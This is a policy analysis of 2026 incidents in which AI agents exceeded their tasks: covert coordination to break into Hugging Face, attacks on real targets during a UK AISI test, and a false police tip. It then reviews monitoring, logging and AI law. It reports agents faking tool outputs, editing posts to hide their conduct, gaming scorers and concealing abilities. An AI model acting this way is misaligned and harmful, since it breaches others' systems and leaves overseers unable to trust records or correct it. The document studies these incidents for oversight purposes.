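### How operators found out

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave one another notes in a shared store of software packages. Many went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that took part in the attack.

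OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that the company had earlier chances to notice. Agents in training had left such notes since May 12, and an internal team observed some of this activity around May 26. On June 27, an alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after the store crashed, responders found that somebody had gained administrator access to it, so they took it offline. Testing resumed on July 7, and within two days the agents had a new message board.

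The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked, and OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies discovered only on July 20, after another alert, that credentials in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. Better logs would not have stopped the test, which went on even though the responders of June 27 had good records and understood what the agents were doing.

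UK AISI noticed its own incident much sooner. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge. In ten of them, agents acted against real people or organisations, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, a security alert went off because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, since nobody was watching the tests as they ran. An agent that did the same things without Tor might have continued for longer.

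Anthropic took longer to find its cases. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude was told it had no internet access, but had it by mistake and got into other organisations' systems. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the search missed and staff came across in August while gathering material for METR.

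Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents again, but nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of the search. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added some less serious cases, some of them on US government websites. In some, Claude had bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. In others, it had submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. Fortune reported on one of these submissions, a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent in July to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month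 delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". An alarm for unusual network traffic would probably not have gone off, because browsing agents fill in forms all the time.

| Incident | How the operator found out | How long it took | What the records settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Security alert, then matching credentials | 9 days from the start of the break-in, 10 weeks from the first note | Which agents took part, how they coordinated, and much of why |
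| UK AISI's hacking test | Alert about data leaving through Tor | 3 days | The 19 actions, but not when the agent knew its targets were real |
| Claude's access to outside systems in January | Chance discovery of transcripts that a search had missed | About 7 months | That the access happened, and that a wider search found no further case as serious |
| False police tip | Anthropic's review of its tests and internal use | About 2 months | That Claude sent the tip |

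### What investigators could establish

METR's investigation is the most detailed of these. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they had access to the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning. The agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

The reasoning also gives evidence of motive. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 had shown interest in the program that scored their test, and for about 60 this seemed to be the main reason for joining. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got their answers, and they wanted to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's report instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions. METR's figures come from an AI agent's classification that nobody checked in detail,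 and many agents had both motives, so even the raw reasoning did not fully establish why the agents attacked.

Most of METR's transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because restarts had wiped recent entries. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. If the gaps fell at random, a chain of ten messages would be complete only about 35% of the time. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Some agents had also communicated off the board, for example through outside services, and an operator who logs only the approved channel will miss such contact.

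The agents' names, which they had chosen themselves, also caused confusion. METR thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project until its third visit, when it learned that PHASEONE was an agent. PHASEONE had handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work traceable to it.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, one person would need about 65 working years to read them all. METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third suggested that a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code was less worrying because the other agents on the board had approved it. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis,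 but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

A transcript contains the reasons an agent wrote down. To find out whether those reasons affected its actions, investigators have to rerun the situation with something changed. METR could not do this with the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. UK AISI could do it with Mythos 5, which had often reasoned that its targets were simulated. UK AISI (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The belief in a simulation therefore probably doesn't explain the attacks.

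Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, and warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that accepts "this is only a simulation" will let the attack through. Anthropic examined the same runs, and its report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), likewise counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Two organisations with different interests can check each other's reading in this way if both have the full transcripts.

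### When agents alter the record

All of this assumes that the records are genuine, but agents sometimes try to change them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a May 2026 METR report that documented 44 incidents in which agents at four large developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some of the agents had tried to hide what they did. In UK AISI's incident, an agent whose code was criticised publicly edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Someone who saw only the edited page would have been misled, but the institute could compare the page with the record of the agent's run.

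The agents at OpenAI went further and faked some of their tool calls. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. In one transcript, the recorded command should print "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST" because a different command had run. All the fakes METR found were small experiments like this one, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. The true number is probably higher, because METR's automated search missed several fakes that the investigators knew about from other evidence. They also could not rule out subtler fakes.

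OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, since the transcripts with the fake outputs came from OpenAI. The two statements could both be true if OpenAI's monitors read a separate record. Either way, the agents' reasoning revealed what they were doing. They wrote openly about fooling an automated scorer and seemed to assume that it would not read what they wrote there.

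Signing each entry from outside the agent's reach, as Ghosh did, protects a log against later changes. A common addition is to give each entry *eᵢ* a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

If someone changes entry 40, its fingerprint and all the later ones change too, and an operator who keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere will notice. But the method only protects what the log originally contained, so it would have preserved "SPOOFTEST". To catch a false entry, the operator needs a second record from a machine the agent doesn't control, such as the server that received the command. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared two such records and realised that they were investigating the same incident.

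### Identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring

Two years before these incidents, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed three measures: identifiers that show which agent is acting, logs of what it does, and monitoring while it runs. More informative versions of each measure tend to intrude further on users' privacy.

If every request had carried a signed identifier naming OpenAI, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI during the attack instead of learning the source a week later. But the agents used other people's credentials and sent their traffic through outside services, and agents that do this would presumably omit the identifier too. The operator's network would therefore have to attach it, and websites would have to be wary of automated traffic without one.

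Current practice falls far short of that. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents, found no established standards for how agents should behave on the web. Some are designed to imitate human browsing and bypass anti-bot protections. A label on the form would have let the Philadelphia police see at once that a machine had sent the tip.

Identifiers are easier to enforce inside a company, where software can number every agent and record which agent assigned it each task. With those records, METR would not have had to puzzle over "PHASEONE".

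Activity logs were useful mostly after an incident had happened. Operators can also search them for older incidents. UK AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, containing close to four million messages, when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. But this requires someone to keep logs, and a person who runs a freely available model on a home computer may keep none. Chan and colleagues consider whether companies that supply computing power or online tools could keep records in such cases, which would give those companies a lot of information about other people's activities.

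Since the summer, operators have put much of their effort into real-time monitoring. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute had introduced it by October 1 and was resuming most of its tests. OpenAI used to focus its monitoring of written reasoning on internal coding. It is now extending that monitoring and aims to cover all work in which a model uses tools. OpenAI says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

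Speed also matters. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On July 11, agents posted working credentials to their message board 26 minutes after they first got confidential settings from Hugging Face's systems. A response that took an hour would have been too late to prevent the posting, though an alarm the day before would have left plenty of time.

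A monitor can also block actions automatically. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a classifier must rarely flag harmless actions. If it flags one in 1,000, an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions has a 63% chance of being stopped. A developer can accept that risk in a test of hacking skills, but a customer whose agent has worked for two days may not.

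### What developers disclose

The public knows about these incidents because the organisations chose to publish them, but they withheld some information. OpenAI removed certain technical details from METR's report. Anthropic did not name the owners of the websites Claude had misused, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Developers publish much less about the safety of their ordinary products. The 2025 AI Agent Index rates 13 of its 30 agents at the highest levels of autonomy. Only four of those 13 have published safety tests of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 25 of the 30 agents have no published internal safety results, and 23 have no published data from outside testers.

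A developer may have run tests without publishing the results. But a deployer can't rely on the underlying model's test results instead, because the software and instructions around a model can greatly change its behaviour. When OpenAI repeated its hacking test with the software and instructions that ChatGPT users get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

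Almost all the agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the company that deploys an agent often depends on records that another company holds. A bank can log its agent's tool calls and messages, but usually not the model's raw reasoning. METR needed both kinds of record to explain the attack on Hugging Face, and it got them because OpenAI invited it in, then invited it back twice. A bank investigating its own incident would need a contract or a law to give it the same access.

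## What laws and standards require, and what they would have to require

The main laws on advanced AI in Europe and the United States require companies to keep records, publish documents and report serious incidents. None explicitly requires anyone to be able to read a system's reasoning. An operator could comply with most of these laws while running an agent whose reasons for acting nobody could discover, although the European rules on human oversight may be an exception.

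### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Articles 12 to 14 of the EU AI Act cover logs, information for deployers and human oversight. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their use. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these uses. The duties were to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them until December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives a 12-month delay, to August 2028.

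Suppose a bank uses an agent to assess loan applications. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires the system to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. The bank could meet this requirement with an agent whose reasoning nobody can read. The log would list the documents the agent opened and the decisions it made, but Article 12 doesn't require the log to include the reasons for those decisions.

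Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The words "where applicable" seem to allow systems with no such ability. A developer could probably comply by documenting what the agent's scores mean and how often they are wrong.

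Article 14 is harder to satisfy. It requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use, which includes understanding its limitations, interpreting its output correctly, and overriding or stopping it. On a lenient reading, a trained employee with error statistics and a stop button is enough. On a stricter reading, the employee must also be able to tell a sound decision from a faulty one. If the agent rejects an applicant after confusing two people's debts, the employee can reverse the decision but may see no reason to. The article also requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy, which favours the stricter reading for agents. No court has ruled on which reading is correct, because the duties don't apply yet.

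These articles would not cover many of the agents that worry safety researchers. A coding agent at a software company probably isn't high-risk under the Act, however capable it is. The Act also mostly exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

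Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, which have applied since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign in 2025.

The code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models. Their developers must assess risks including loss of control, and explain to the Commission's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The code mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning only as an example of an emerging safeguard. It also asks developers to give some independent evaluators access to the chain of thought, if one is available.

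A developer could therefore follow the code with a model that writes no readable reasoning, if it had other evidence that the model was safe. But a developer whose safety case depends on reading the chain of thought should identify the loss of readable reasoning as a condition that would undermine it. This comes closer to a duty to notice when a model becomes opaque than anything in the American laws.

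The bank in the example would gain little from these rules. They require a model's developer to give documentation of the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, but they don't require the developer to share the raw reasoning from a particular run.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the successor to a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Its main duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, catastrophic risks include the risk that a model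 materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

The law requires a developer's framework to address the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly extends the company's risk assessments to some internal models. Developers must describe their methods and follow them, but the law sets no standard for how well the methods must work. A developer that could not read its model's reasoning could therefore comply by publishing an honest account of how it monitors the model's actions.

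The duty to report incidents can make an opaque model look safer. Developers must report when a model deceives them to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. They have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. Suppose two developers' models each do this ten times in a year. One developer discovers eight of the incidents, and the other, with poorer monitoring, discovers one. The state would receive eight reports from the first developer and one from the second.

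New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. Davis Polk notes that large developers must implement, publish and follow their frameworks. They have 72 hours to report an incident, much less time than in California. As it stands, a developer with an unreadable model could comply with this law too. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules, so it may be able to ask for more detail about monitoring.

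Lawmakers weakened the RAISE Act before it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that they cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company above the revenue threshold, compared with 3% under the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

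New York's changes support the claim in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with ten principles for governing AI and finds that it aligns with them only partially or vaguely. It also asks whether a law built around disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk. An opaque model makes this difficult because developers can't disclose what they don't know about it.

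Federal law may also replace the state rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an order in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives released a draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would also require audits of leading developers twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

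### Publishing how monitorable a model is

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, recommended four norms to keep models' written reasoning useful. Developers should publish standard tests of monitorability and avoid training the reasoning to "look nice". They should also prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, and consider monitorability when deciding whether to accept a change to a model. For example, a developer might give up a slight gain in capability if it made the reasoning much harder to read.

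The Forum calls several of these recommendations only one consideration among many, so a developer could override them and still follow the Forum's advice. OpenAI has gone further on measurement. In April, Guan and colleagues promised that the company would include monitorability results in system cards for future frontier reasoning models, and OpenAI added results for several older models. But the promise applies only "as long as CoT monitorability remains an important layer" of the company's safety strategy. If written reasoning stopped being informative, OpenAI could stop relying on it and stop publishing the scores that would show the decline.

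A law could make publication permanent, but it would have to deal with noise in the scores. In Guan and colleagues' hint tests, the estimated effect of a hint is

effect = p₁ − p₀

where *p₁* is the rate of hinted answers with the hint and *p₀* the rate without it. The researchers run each version of a question 30 times. If 500 hints have no real effect, chance alone will make nearly half of them seem to have one. A monitor that finds no influence on those answers is right, but it would lose points for missing it.

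Guan and colleagues therefore use about 60% of the runs, or 18 of each version, to decide whether to keep a question. They keep it only if

effect > 1.96 × standard error

and calculate the score from the other runs. Only about 12 of the 500 useless hints would pass this first check. However, a hint that really raised the rate from 20% to 40% would usually fail too, because with 18 runs the effect has to exceed about 29 percentage points.

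The correction changed one of OpenAI's own findings, that a model seemed to become less monitorable late in training when tested for deliberate underperformance. By then the model had mostly stopped underperforming, and the remaining cases were largely noise. So few questions now pass the filter at that stage that Guan and colleagues consider any score too unreliable to report. A law that set a minimum score would have to specify what happens when a developer has no reliable score. Otherwise the developer could release a model with that part of its report blank.

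### Practices during training

Most of the duties in California and New York concern incidents and published documents. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while developers are still building and testing models, and that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices for managing those risks. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a rule that applied only when a model reached customers would have come too late.

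The institute published this guidance in October, after the British prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with "appropriate transparency". The institute wants to develop practices with the industry that could later inform formal standards, and isn't seeking to impose requirements. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the guidance as a response to gaps that appear during training and evaluation.

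OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes a more demanding requirement, that developers produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, daily operations and incident investigation. OpenAI accepts that a safety case for an AI model can't yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour nobody predicted.

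Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a safety case as applying to a given context of use. A safety case for a coding agent that relies on an engineer reviewing every change would therefore not cover the same model running a company's servers overnight.

### Safety cases that depend on monitoring

A safety case based on the chain of thought has to show that the model can't do anything sufficiently dangerous without writing out its reasoning, and that a monitor will detect any dangerous act that requires written reasoning.

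The first claim could expire quickly. Suppose a developer argues that the simplest dangerous act needs as much reasoning as a mathematics problem that takes a strong student two hours. UK AISI estimated that GPT-6 Astra could solve problems of about 40 minutes without written working. If this ability doubled every year, as it had before Astra, the model's successors would reach two hours after

log₂(120 / 40) ≈ 1.6 years

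But Astra's figure was more than six times that of any model the institute had tested before. If the next model made another jump of that size, its figure would be about four hours and the safety case would fail. Two hours isn't a sharp limit either, because a model may solve some problems much longer than its estimate. Mathematics problems are also a rough substitute for dangerous acts. The developer would at least have to repeat the measurement for every model.

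The second claim could fail even if the model has to write. The model could drift away from ordinary English during training, hide a message inside innocent text, or reason with concepts that people don't have. Testing a monitor on today's text would give little assurance about any of these. The developer would need separate tests for each, and a plan for what to do if one failed.

### Access for outside investigators

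Outside investigators could check a developer's safety case if they had access to raw reasoning and activations. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR could read the raw reasoning only because OpenAI agreed. A law could require developers to grant such access after a serious incident or before releasing a model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before deployment and support independent assessments. The audits in the House draft could serve a similar purpose if auditors could see more than a model's answers.

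The Frontier Model Forum does not recommend publishing raw reasoning, because developers who expected the public to read it would be under pressure to make it look respectable. This is a good reason to give a few investigators confidential access instead. Confidential access would not remove the problem entirely, since a regulator that fined developers for alarming sentences in the reasoning would give them an incentive to train those sentences away. To avoid this, the regulator could penalise developers for hiding or altering the reasoning, but not for what it contains.

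Developers also have commercial reasons to keep this material secret. A rival can train its own model on another model's raw reasoning, and anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without paying for it. ZwillGen notes that SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, though excessive redaction could defeat the purpose of publishing. The law requires developers to explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. Investigators could work on the developer's premises, as METR did, so that the weights and transcripts don't have to leave.

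### Limits on unwritten reasoning

This access would help little if a model reasoned in activations that nobody could interpret. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants developers to avoid such latent reasoning, other things being equal, until interpretability offers insight similar to what readable text gives. A government could turn this preference into a legal limit on opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations that never passes through readable text.

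Such a limit would be hard to apply. Google's DiffusionGemma, for example, would clearly meet a limit of 25,000 only if regulators accepted that people can understand its intermediate drafts, and developers would have a strong incentive to argue that they can.

A limit on depth would also address only one cause of the problem. OpenAI's November study found that better pretraining increases what a model can do without writing, so a model could stay under the limit and still do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The limit would be most useful against the steepest increases in depth, such as running the same layers dozens of times for every token.

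### Slowing down when monitoring falls behind

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it made these changes. The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

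On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). If developers could not show that monitoring was good enough, they would have to hold back further increases in capability. The same analysis points out that OpenAI doesn't specify the first limit or the evidence a developer would need, and that an agreement would also have to name who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause.

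OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a limit. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expects a limit on perplexity to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can also increase a model's control over its written reasoning, so a limit meant to protect operators' ability to monitor models could encourage training that weakens it.

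People who think inspection will never keep up with capability propose not building superintelligence at all. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to a November article in Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. It hasn't become law. Reason opposes the bill and argues that it would criminalise AI that people already use.

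If governments banned superintelligent systems, they would not have to decide how transparent such systems must be, but they would still have to determine whether a model had the forbidden abilities. A model that concealed its abilities could pass their tests, as Cedar did in UK AISI's auditing game. A ban on precursors would make such mistakes less serious, because officials could stop development well before it reached a dangerous level. But setting the limit lower would also ban more systems that are useful and harmless.

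### How much transparency is enough

Every rule that could stop a release needs a threshold, and nobody has agreed on one. A minimum score for monitors would not be enough by itself, because even a monitor with a nearly perfect score can miss harmful runs and bury reviewers in false alarms. The necessary quality depends on how an operator uses the system. If agents complete *N* runs a year, a fraction *p* of them is harmful, and the operator can tolerate *a* harmful runs that nobody catches, the monitor has to catch at least

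1 − a / (N × p)

of the harmful ones. With 100 million runs, one in a million harmful, and a tolerance of one, the monitor has to catch 99%. A company with a million runs would expect only one harmful run a year, so it would meet the same standard with no monitor at all. If the true rate of harm were ten times higher than people believed, the large operator's monitor would have to catch 99.9% and the small operator's 90%.

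The operator doesn't know *p*, since the monitor is one of its main ways of finding out. The tolerance should also differ between systems. A bank might accept a few wrongly processed forms that nobody notices, but no operator could accept even one undetected release of a dangerous model. Regulators could start by setting different requirements for different kinds of access, as the EU AI Act already does for different uses. They would then require stronger evidence for an agent that can change other companies' systems than for one that only drafts emails.

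Competition makes developers reluctant to accept any of this alone. Suppose two rivals each have 100 units of computing power, and one uses 20 of them for monitoring. The other has 25% more computing power for everything else. If both have to use 20 units for monitoring, neither gains an advantage. OpenAI makes this argument for shared rules, and says its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. But the rules would have to apply to every serious competitor, including those in other countries.

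### The case against mandates and the reply

Opponents of mandates can point out that the science is very young. UK AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) acknowledges that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. A law could make developers keep using a technique after better ones exist, or forbid one that turns out to be valuable. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of process supervision, which rewards a model for good individual steps of reasoning. It may make models safer but may also require training on the chain of thought, so a legal ban on such training could rule it out before anyone knew whether the safety benefit outweighed any loss of transparency.

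Mandates also cost money, and different governments can each impose their own. According to the Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the technology trade group TechNet opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. Trump's order objects to "50 discordant" state standards. OpenAI also asks for harmonised rules, but wants governments to act urgently and revise the rules as they learn.

The objection that the science is young is strong against a law that fixes an architecture or a minimum score, but much weaker against one that requires developers to measure monitorability, publish any decline, keep raw records and give investigators access after an incident. None of these duties depends on a particular technique working, and they would produce the evidence lawmakers would need to write better rules later. New York's system suits this gradual revision because an office can change some of the details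 without a new law.

Voluntary norms can also fail even when developers intend to follow them. OpenAI and Anthropic both accidentally exposed chains of thought to the systems that calculate rewards, despite policies against it. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* raises the need for organisational practices that reliably prevent such errors before they affect several frontier models. A law could require an automatic check for this exposure during training without dictating how developers train their models.

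Duties to measure and disclose would let governments know when a model had become harder to monitor, but would not stop a company from releasing it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Officials with that power would have to decide, as OpenAI did by itself with Astra, whether better behaviour in tests justifies releasing a model whose reasoning is harder to read.
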